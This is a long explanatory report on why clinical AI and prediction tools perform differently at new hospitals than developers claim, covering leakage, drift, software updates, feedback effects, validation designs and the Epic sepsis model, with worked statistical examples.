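According to *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, the AUROC at a new hospital depends on both the case mix and whether the model's weights are right for the patients there. The AUROC can therefore fall even when the weights are right. A more worrying possibility is that it stays steady when the weights are wrong, because a more varied set of patients can make up for predictors that have become weaker.

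### Thresholds and definitions of illness

A tool's accuracy depends on the type of alert threshold a hospital uses as well as its level. A hospital that flags everyone with a predicted risk above 20% will get more alerts in a winter when more patients are ill. One that flags the riskiest tenth of its patients will get the same number of alerts all year, but more of those alerts will be false when fewer patients are ill.

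Two hospitals can also use the same name for different illnesses. For seven conditions, including acute kidney injury and anaemia, *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* compares a label taken from diagnosis codes with four taken from laboratory results, which range from any abnormality to severe disease. Sepsis has no single gold-standard definition, as Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) note in *Transforming sepsis management*. The sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, had disappointing results in an outside test, which Lasko and colleagues attribute partly to that test's more careful definition of sepsis.

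Suppose the developer of the tool that flags 140 of 1,000 patients counted only severe kidney injury, which 50 patients had, and the tool flagged 45 of them. A hospital that also counts milder injury finds another 50 ill patients, 20 of whom the tool had flagged. Sensitivity drops from 90% to 65%, but PPV rises from 32% to 46% because 20 false alerts now count as true ones. A vendor and a critic could correctly cite different figures for the same night's alerts.

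### Leakage

Leakage means that a model's training or test data contained information that won't be available when the tool makes its prediction. It makes the developer's accuracy figure too high from the start.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, demonstrated label leakage by deliberately building models that had it. They predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to one American medical centre, where staff finalise the codes after discharge. The models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record. Influential codes included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care, so the models were partly using records of the outcome to predict it.

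Ramadan and colleagues then looked at published studies that used the same family of databases. Of 92 that predicted an event within the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used such codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation warns against it. These were research models, so the share of commercial tools with this fault could be quite different.

Some leaks are harder to spot than a code for brain death. Lasko and colleagues describe training sets in which the records of sepsis patients stop when sepsis begins, while everyone else's run until discharge. A model trained on them can use the length of the record, or a sign that the patient is nearly ready to go home, to identify people who never had sepsis. On a live ward, the records are still being written, so the model no longer has these clues.

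The most common clue a model uses may be the clinicians' own suspicion. A doctor who is worried about sepsis orders a lactate test and perhaps starts antibiotics. If those orders are among the model's inputs, it can score highly by flagging patients the doctor was already worried about. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with models trained on 42.9 million admissions. The models used only demographic details, information available at admission and first-day charges, which record what clinicians chose to do but contain no test results. For death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.89, close to that of published models that had the full medical record.

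A tool that relies on clinicians' suspicion may alert doctors who have already acted, so an impressive accuracy figure may come with little practical benefit. Its accuracy also depends on local habits. In a hypothetical example, doctors at one hospital order a lactate test for 80% of the patients who turn out to have sepsis and 10% of the others. Predicting sepsis from whether the test was ordered, ignoring its result, then gives an AUROC of 0.85 (counting ties as half). At a second hospital, nurses take the test from 90% of all arrivals, with or without sepsis, and the same method gives an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

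Lasko and colleagues consider it fair for a model to use these clues if they are available in time, since radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why. On that view, the developer's figure can be genuine, and the mistake is to assume that the clues mean the same thing elsewhere.

### Scanners, codes and missing data

With image-reading tools, the machine that made the image affects the score. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses on 498 machines in the UK, though it did not run any AI on the images. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated an update from the scanner's manufacturer that sharpened the images, which immediately upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity. The AI developer would have no control over such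 an update. Setting a separate threshold for each machine can be enough to correct the problem, and doing so cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*.

Tools that read health records depend on labels instead. Hospitals that share a standard coding system for laboratory tests can still use different codes for equivalent tests, according to Lasko and colleagues, and they may report results in different units. For example, a result of 1.0 mg/dL for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is about 88 µmol/L. If the software is built for mg/dL but receives the value in µmol/L, a healthy patient will appear to have complete kidney failure. This error is easy to spot on one patient's chart but much harder to spot in a score calculated from a hundred inputs.

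Clinicians usually test when they expect to find something, so a model can treat a missing result as a sign of health. That inference is reasonable at a hospital where doctors test selectively, but not at one where results are missing because the laboratory is slow.

### Software updates

The tool itself may also change. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of a Korean company's chest X-ray software on the same 2,708 people from a tuberculosis screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City. The newer version had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.76. It also gave higher scores, with a median of 0.61 against 0.35, so at the old threshold of 0.217 sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 96.4% and specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%.

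A programme that installed the update but kept its old threshold would have found 17 more people with tuberculosis and sent 553 more people without it for a sputum test. Raising the threshold to 0.480 brought sensitivity to 90.4% and specificity to 43.2%, about what they had been before the update. The gain in AUROC made no difference at the sensitivity such programmes aim for. Codlin and colleagues add that developers have given users little guidance on what changes between versions or how to adjust.

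Both specificities look poor partly because of who was in the test set. The programme X-rayed 30,135 people but generally took sputum only from those whose image a radiologist had judged suspicious, and the test set includes only people with a sputum result. Nearly all the people without the disease in it were therefore hard to rule out. The comparison between versions is sound, but neither specificity is a good guide to how the software would perform on everyone who comes for screening.

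The same thing happened with CAD4TB, a rival product with a 100-point scale. *CAD4TB software updates* reports results for three versions at a threshold of 40, and the threshold at which each version came closest to a radiologist's sensitivity.

| Version | AUROC | Sensitivity at 40 | Specificity at 40 | Threshold closest to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 40 |
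| 6 | 0.79 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 20 |

A clinic that kept its threshold at 40 would have missed about one case in nine with version 6 and one in three with version 7. A product page that gave only the AUROC would not show this difference, and the three versions would look interchangeable. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 review of tuberculosis software, recommends that programmes treat an update like a change to a clinical intervention, with a new threshold and a plan for going back to the old version.

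A software update can improve a tool's accuracy. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the mammography tool Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening exams. With the newer version, the AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of all exams given that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. A clinic that kept its threshold at 10 would have flagged more of these cancers with almost no extra work.

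The improvement did not extend to interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result. The newer version gave the top score to 89 of these 200 cancers, and the older version to 90. The newer version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy, compared with 25.2% for the older version. The newer version seems better at spotting what radiologists already regard as suspicious, which is more useful for saving them time than for finding what they miss.

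### Drift

A tool's performance can also change while its software stays the same, as patients, staff habits and data systems change. Researchers call this drift, and two recent studies measured it in installed tools.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients at high risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The study applied the original formula to more than five million veterans a year. For the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, PPV fell from 18.3% in the 2016 scores to 14.3% in the 2020 scores. The false-positive rate rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but in a population that size this meant about 18,300 extra false positives. The AUROC stayed stable.

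Most of the fall in PPV comes from lower prevalence. The share of veterans who were admitted or died dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. At that lower prevalence, the 2016 sensitivity (about 48%) and false-positive rate give a PPV of about 15%. The health service always flags the top tenth, so when fewer veterans fall ill, more of those it flags will not be admitted or die. Kolla and colleagues also left out the inputs that had changed most and refitted the score, but this did not reduce the drift.

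Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, so the timing suggests that the pandemic caused the later drift. Some admissions may be missing because veterans who were ill stayed away from hospital. If so, the score predicted their health better than the figures suggest.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four tools in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. Below 1, the high predictions are generally too high and the low ones too low. For a tool that predicted deterioration on the wards, the slope was 1.01 in the validation before launch, 0.88 in the first six months of use and 0.71 after that. Its AUROC over the same periods was 0.82, 0.81 and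 0.78, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the problem months late. It was less clear that calibration worsened first for a radiology tool, whose AUROC had already fallen from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months.

Changes in the patients explained little of the decline, which was more closely linked to late or missing data. The inputs missing from the ward tool were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the software ran, and notes that staff had not finished. These associations come from four anonymous tools at one organisation, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a Toronto study of 143,049 patients in seven hospitals, did detect shifts that came from demographics and hospital type, as well as from laboratory assays.

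### Feedback

When a warning tool prompts treatment that works, the tool looks less accurate than it is. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The tool flags 200 patients, including 60 of the 100. Doctors treat everyone flagged, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 60, so 30 correct warnings look like false alarms.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Treatment saves half |
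|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 70 |
| Those whom the tool had flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Apparent PPV | 30% | 15% |

Because the tool has prevented 30 deteriorations, it appears much less accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. They suggest checking how often clinicians follow the alerts, because poor apparent accuracy combined with high compliance may be a sign that the tool is working.

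Feedback can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that estimates survival for patients with severe lung failure, at a hospital that denies ECMO (a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body) to anyone with less than a 10% chance of surviving. The model estimates a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients. They are denied ECMO and die, so the prediction looks right. When developers retrain the model on those deaths, its estimate drops to 0%, and nobody finds out whether ECMO would have saved some of them.

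Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the first kind of feedback in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, observed sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms and positive predictive value about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. Negative predictive value was unaffected, because alerts don't change the treatment of patients who never get one. In the constructed example it is 95% in both columns, since 40 of the 800 unflagged patients deteriorate either way.

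Ansari and colleagues also derive a correction. In the example, it adds the 30 patients whom treatment saved to the 70 who deteriorated. The tool missed 40 of these 100 patients, which gives the true sensitivity of 60%. The 30 are hard to count because no record lists events that did not happen. Ansari and colleagues estimate the number from how well the treatment works and how much more often clinicians give it after the tool arrives. An error in either estimate leads to an error in the corrected figure. Their results come from simulations, so they don't establish how large the distortion is in any particular hospital.

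Treatment can distort an accuracy figure even before anyone installs the tool. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would die. Patients who also had asthma did well in the data because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model's developers wanted to use it to decide who could safely go home, where a patient with both conditions would be in danger. Its figures were accurate for patients receiving the usual hospital care, and the developers had stated that they were assuming low-risk patients would do as well without it.

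### Where to look in a description

A buyer can anticipate most of these problems if the developer's description includes the relevant information. For leakage, Ramadan and colleagues want developers to publish a short statement of where each type of input comes from and when it becomes available. Providing the information about the other problems would take little more effort.

| Cause | What it can do to the figure | Line that would reveal it |
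|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Changes PPV, and often sensitivity and specificity | Numbers of ill and well patients in the test, and how the developer chose them |
| Case mix | Raises or lowers AUROC, sensitivity and specificity | Who the well patients were, what the developer excluded, and results by severity |
| Alert threshold | Trades missed cases against false alerts | The threshold behind each figure, and whether customers can change it |
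| Definition of illness | Changes who counts as ill | The exact reference standard, including any time window |
| Leakage | Inflates the developer's own figure | Each input and when it becomes available |
| Scanners | Shifts scores up or down | Makes, models and image-processing versions in the test |
| Coding and missing data | Feeds the tool wrong or absent values | Codes and units that the tool expects, and how it handles gaps |
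| Software update | Changes what a given score means | Version tested, version on sale, and any change to the score scale |
| Drift | Makes an old figure out of date | Dates of the test data, and any results since release |
| Feedback | Makes a useful tool look poor, or a harmful one look accurate | Whether clinicians could see the output during the test |

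## How a claim is checked against a tool in use

### From a sentence to a testable statement

If a product page promised 90% sensitivity for brain bleeds, a poor result at one hospital could not contradict it, because the vendor could reply that the hospital had the wrong patients, software version or definition of a bleed. To test the promise, the hospital has to settle those points in writing before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, people can choose the answers that suit them, whether they want to buy the tool or get rid of it.

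| Part of the statement | Constructed example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool version | Version 3.2, with no updates during the test | The vendor blames a poor result on old software |
| Patients | Every adult who has a non-contrast head CT in the emergency department, including blurred scans | Staff leave out the difficult scans |
| Reference standard | Two radiologists who have not seen the tool's output, and a third if they disagree | Readers drift towards the tool's answer |
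| Threshold | The vendor's default setting | Someone adjusts it until the figure looks right |
| Unit of analysis | One result per patient, from the first scan | Patients with many scans count many times |
| Figure | Sensitivity of 90% | The vendor cites whichever measure came out well |
| Margin | The hospital will accept a sensitivity of 85% or more | Any shortfall, however small, counts as failure |

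Some of the details needed to check a claim have to come from the vendor. The AMA suggests asking for the number of unique patients in the developer's test, the number of data points each patient contributed, and the mix of normal and abnormal cases.

A check of an early-warning tool also needs to cover timing, because alerts that arrive after clinicians have acted still count toward its sensitivity. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reporting the share of patients whose score first crossed the threshold before clinicians recognised the problem, and how long before.

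### A worked test

In the constructed example, suppose that 200 patients turn out to have a bleed and that the tool flagged 164 of them. Its local sensitivity is 82%. Another 200 patients would give a slightly different figure, so the hospital also needs a 95% interval, the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with this result. A common approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

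Here p is the measured share and n is the number of ill patients. The formula gives an interval of 77% to 87%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 76% to 87%. Both intervals are below 90%, so the claim fails at this hospital. Both include 85%, so the tool may still meet the hospital's minimum, but the test has not established that it does.

If the tool had flagged 16 of only 20 ill patients, nearly the same rate, the interval would run from 58% to 92%, and the test could not have ruled out the vendor's claim.

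Even with 200 ill patients, the hospital would fail to confirm a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% about half the time. A tool that flagged 180 of them would have an interval starting just above 85%, so the hospital could accept it, but a tool with 90% sensitivity will often flag fewer than 180.

Finding enough ill patients takes the most work. If 10% of patients have the disease, a study needs about 2,000 patients to find 200 who are ill. If 1% have it, the study needs about 20,000, which would take a department with 50 eligible patients a day more than a year.

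Reviewers also have to look for cases among the patients whom the tool did not flag. If specificity is 90%, there are 17,856 of these patients, including the 36 cases it missed. Checking a random tenth of them takes less work than checking them all but gives a much less precise estimate. Reviewers might find four missed cases, which suggests about 40 in total and a sensitivity of 80%. But they could easily find four by chance if the true number of missed cases were anywhere from about 11 to 102, so the sensitivity could be between about 62% and 94%.

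### Stored records

Retrospective external validation is usually the cheapest study design. A hospital or research team runs the tool on stored records from patients whose data the developer did not use, then compares the output with a reference standard. This can test the developer's accuracy figures without putting patients at risk.

The study has to be large enough. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as a starting point, because the number depends on the model, the setting and the measure. For a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 inpatients, they calculated that 347 patients would be enough to estimate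 the AUROC with the precision they wanted, but that estimating calibration would require 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate.

They also simulated 100 validation studies of that model, each with 100 patients, assuming that its predictions were perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed rate ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. A hospital relying on one such study could have rejected an accurate tool.

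Stored records are also more complete than live ones. By the time a researcher extracts them, late laboratory results have arrived and staff have finished their notes, so the tool gets information it would not have had at the bedside. If clinicians were already using the tool, its alerts may have changed the recorded outcomes.

### Silent runs

In a silent run, the tool processes data from current patients, but clinicians do not see its output. *STEP* (2026), which concerns AI for pathology slides, specifies that the model should be frozen, meaning nobody changes it during the test. The hospital needs to connect the tool to its data systems and have someone outside the clinical team collect the results. It can then see how the tool handles incoming data, with patient outcomes unaffected by the tool's alerts.

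In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested their own model, which used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on the original test images but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent run. There it flagged every kidney, so its specificity was 0%. Its sensitivity rose from 92% to 100%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only that measure.

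The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

The team had set the alert threshold to give about 90% sensitivity, but even after the fix it gave 98% sensitivity and only 32% specificity, compared with 69% specificity on the original test images. They then retrained the model with the silent-run data and tested it on new patients, where the AUROC was 0.91 and specificity was 54%. The 136 observations of obstructed kidneys in the first silent run came from only 45 children, so a confidence interval that treated them as 136 separate patients would be too narrow.

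A silent run cannot show that a tool helps anyone, because nobody acts on its output. It can also miss problems that arise only when clinicians are waiting for an answer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language-model tool that gives clinicians at Penda, a group of primary care clinics, feedback during patient visits. Staff who watched clinicians use it found that slow computer systems were delaying the feedback, a problem that testing before deployment had not revealed.

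*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the tool's outputs against a clinical reference standard at the site.

### Several tools on the same cases

A hospital choosing between products can run them all on the same patients, using stored records or a silent run, so that differences in case mix or prevalence cannot explain why one did better. This requires every vendor's cooperation, a single reference standard and comparable thresholds, such as those at which each tool flags the same number of patients.

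Using the same patients also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one tool finds 164 of 200 ill patients and a rival finds 174. If the tools were tested on separate groups of patients, chance could easily explain the difference. When both are tested on the same patients, only the patients on whom they disagree matter to the comparison. If the rival caught 14 patients the first tool missed, and missed four the first tool caught, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time.

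The comparison can still favour the wrong product. If radiologists saw one tool's output while writing the reports used as the reference standard, that tool has an advantage. A tool that rejects difficult scans will look better if the hospital excludes those scans for every product. When several tools score closely, the top scorer has probably benefited from chance, so the hospital should confirm its results on new patients.

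### Before-and-after studies

A before-and-after study compares patient outcomes before and after a hospital switches a tool on. It needs reliable records from both periods. It's the cheapest design that can provide evidence of benefit, but that evidence is weak because the season, the staff and the hospital's other policies may also have changed.

The tool can also change which patients are diagnosed. In a hypothetical example, doctors diagnose 100 patients with sepsis in the months before the tool is installed, and 20 of them die. Afterwards, the tool's alerts lead doctors to test more people and diagnose another 50 patients with milder sepsis, two of whom die. Mortality among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 20% to about 15%, even if the tool prevents no deaths. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this error.

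A stronger version adds a comparison hospital without the tool, or introduces the tool in different wards on different dates. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, ranked quasi-experimental studies, which compare groups without assigning them at random, between observational studies and randomised trials as evidence. They reviewed studies of this kind separately so that evidence about benefit would not be confused with accuracy on old records.

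### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, clinicians or clinics get the tool, so other differences between the groups are due to chance. Penda randomised clinicians. In the comparison group, the tool ran in the background and logged its responses without showing alerts, so researchers could compare visits where clinicians received a warning with visits where they would have received one.

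Trials of patient outcomes have to be large. A trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%. Trials that randomise whole clinics need more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike. *AI as an intervention* recommends using a silent run before the trial to measure an earlier outcome linked to the one that matters.

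Even a large trial may not give a lasting answer. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, describes AI trials as often evaluating "moving targets". A trial that finds no benefit is also hard to interpret without usage logs, because the tool may have been inaccurate, clinicians may have ignored it, or there may have been no effective treatment to give.

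### Monitoring after installation

Continuous monitoring repeats some of these measurements for as long as the tool is in use, so it can detect drift, which a single test cannot. It needs a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses, a record of every change to the software and someone with the authority to switch the tool off.

A fall in sensitivity takes a long time to detect when the condition is rare. A hospital with 2,000 eligible patients a month and a prevalence of 1% has about 20 ill patients a month. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 82%, the tool would miss three or four of them instead of two, and it could take many months to distinguish this from chance. The share of patients flagged and the share of inputs missing are available every day and can give an earlier warning, although neither measures accuracy.

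Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a hospital tests four unrelated measures every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 91%. A useful tool also looks inaccurate when its warnings lead to effective treatment, because the treatment prevents the outcomes the tool predicted.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how clinical AI is evaluated after development. It found only 18 studies, few of which monitored a tool in live use. Monitoring was more useful where it was linked to a way of correcting problems.

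### Calibration and net benefit

A tool can pass a test of sensitivity and still give misleading risk estimates, or be accurate without improving any decisions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both problems with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer.

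The AUROC was 0.91, but the model underestimated the risk. Its predictions added up to about 353 cancers, and the ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.23. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot, which shows the observed rate at each level of predicted risk. If a model overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones, the errors may not show up in a single summary figure.

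Whether the model improves decisions depends on how bad each kind of error is. Doctors can use ADNEX to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, and a common threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% risk of cancer. Choosing that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets one. Net benefit counts the patients correctly flagged and subtracts the false alerts, weighted by this exchange rate:

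Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 women and wrongly flagged 164, so its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44. For comparison, giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of zero, and giving it to everybody has a net benefit of 0.43. ADNEX's advantage over giving everybody advanced surgery is about 0.014, which is equivalent to avoiding about 130 unnecessary advanced operations per 1,000 women without missing any more cancers.

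A decision curve repeats the calculation across a range of thresholds. Clinicians consulted by the researchers considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX, and the model did better than both alternatives throughout that range. The earlier constructed tool, with 45 true alerts and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients, is useful at only some thresholds. If staff would accept nine false alerts for each true one, its net benefit is 0.034. If they would accept only 1.5, it is −0.018, so they would do better to ignore the tool, even though its sensitivity and specificity are still 90%.

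A model can score higher on overall accuracy while making worse predictions. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's calibration, its sensitivity improved but its accuracy fell, so a vendor competing on accuracy would have had a reason to keep the uncorrected version.

### Combining results from several hospitals

Many buyers will rely on tests at other hospitals. A random-effects meta-analysis combines these tests, assuming that a tool's true performance can differ between hospitals, and estimates its average performance and how widely it varies. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) did this for several tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. For the first version of Epic's sepsis model, AUROCs at 11 sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the estimated average was 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70).

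That interval describes the average, and a hospital about to install the tool needs to know what to expect on its own wards. The relevant range is the prediction interval, for which *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives this formula:

average ± t × √(τ² + σ²)

In this formula, σ is the standard error of the average and τ is the standard deviation of the true figures across hospitals. The multiplier t depends on the number of results and is about 2.26 for 11 results. Testing more hospitals shrinks σ but not τ, because τ reflects real differences between hospitals. Patel and colleagues did not report a prediction interval for the sepsis model, but their site results allow a rough estimate. With τ at about 0.063 and σ at about 0.019, the interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.80.

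Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 is entirely above the interval for the average. It partly overlaps the prediction interval, so an individual hospital could still match Epic's figure. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, suggest also reporting the share of comparable settings expected to pass a meaningful level. By a rough estimate of that share, about one hospital in 20 would reach 0.76. This estimate is uncertain because nine of the 11 sites belong to one hospital network and the other two results both come from the University of Michigan.

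I² is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance. It was 99.7% for the sepsis model, but it does not measure how large the differences are. If ten hospitals each tested a million patients and found AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.81, I² would also be close to 100%, because chance causes very little variation in samples that large. A buyer should look at the prediction interval instead.

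Lee and colleagues pooled 34 studies of sepsis prediction and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. That average is a poor guide to any particular product, because the studies covered many different models and, where a paper tested several, the reviewers could use the best one.

### When an apparent failure is an artefact

Before concluding that a tool has failed, a hospital should rule out problems with its own test. If it defined the illness differently from the developer, it can easily check whether that explains the result by scoring the same patients again with the developer's definition. If the tool then reaches 90%, the developer's claim holds, and the hospital has to decide which definition matters to its patients.

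Errors in the reference standard can distort the results more, especially when the condition is rare. Suppose a tool finds 180 of the 200 ill patients among 20,000, as described. The hospital takes its diagnoses from billing codes, which include all 200 but wrongly label one in 500 of the others as ill. That adds about 40 people without the illness, and the tool flags about four of them. The measured sensitivity is then 184 of 240, or 77%, although the true sensitivity is 90%.

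Reviewers who re-examine the cases a tool seems to have missed should check the cases it found just as carefully, without knowing which group each case is in. Checking only the misses can raise the tool's measured sensitivity but not lower it. In the worked test, the tool found 164 cases and seemed to miss 36. If 18 of the 36 turned out not to be bleeds, sensitivity would rise to 164 of 182, or 90%.

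A changed threshold might explain the brain-bleed figures from Chavoshi and colleagues. This kind of change is also easy to check for if the hospital has the tool's raw scores, because it can recalculate sensitivity and specificity at the developer's threshold. If both match the developer's description, the problem is a setting that somebody can change.

Selective publication can make a tool look worse or better. If 20 hospitals each test a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% on 200 ill patients, chance alone will typically produce a lowest result of about 86% and a highest of about 94%. A journal may be more interested in the lowest result, while the vendor will prefer the highest. Patel and colleagues think that unfavourable results may be less likely to be published, in which case their averages are too high. Chance on this scale would not explain the 82% in the worked test, so a hospital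 should calculate the interval before attributing a low result to chance.

### Reporting standards

Reporting standards help readers spot these problems. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance for reporting clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. The earlier TRIPOD guideline already asked researchers to explain how they arrived at their sample size. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends DECIDE-AI for early studies in which clinicians see the output, SPIRIT-AI for the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI for their reports. These standards cover only reporting, so a study can follow them and still have a weak design.

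Silent runs had no formal guidelines as of February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international project called CANAIRI is preparing some.

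## Sepsis alerts and other hospital risk scores

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Quick treatment saves lives, but early sepsis is easy to mistake for other illnesses, so many hospitals use software that checks health records every few minutes and warns staff when a patient's risk looks high. Epic's sepsis model is the best-documented case of a developer's claim that outsiders could test. Epic gave customers accuracy figures for two versions, and researchers have tested both.

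### Version 1 and the Michigan test

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about the patient and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting quirks of the training data. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in a model brief available only to customers.

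In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis, or about 840 of 2,540. Of its alerts, 12% were correct, which implies about 6,100 false alerts.

In the University of Michigan account, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on those labels learns to identify the cases that clinicians recognise, at about the time they recognise them. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had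 just started treatment, a form of leakage.

Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two teams disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. A later result supports him. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83. That is the top of Epic's range, so the claim could hold at another hospital under a similar definition, but the definition was a poor guide to whether the alerts would tell staff anything new.

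Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes, it said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts. But the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and the choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63 because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

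Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". That is about 7% of the stays with sepsis, so these seem to be the same patients behind the 7% figure that the researchers had cited as evidence of how little the model added.

### Predictions made before treatment

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores calculated after clinicians had already acted. The study covered 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It used each patient's highest score and repeated the analysis with three cut-off times.

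| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Before that order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

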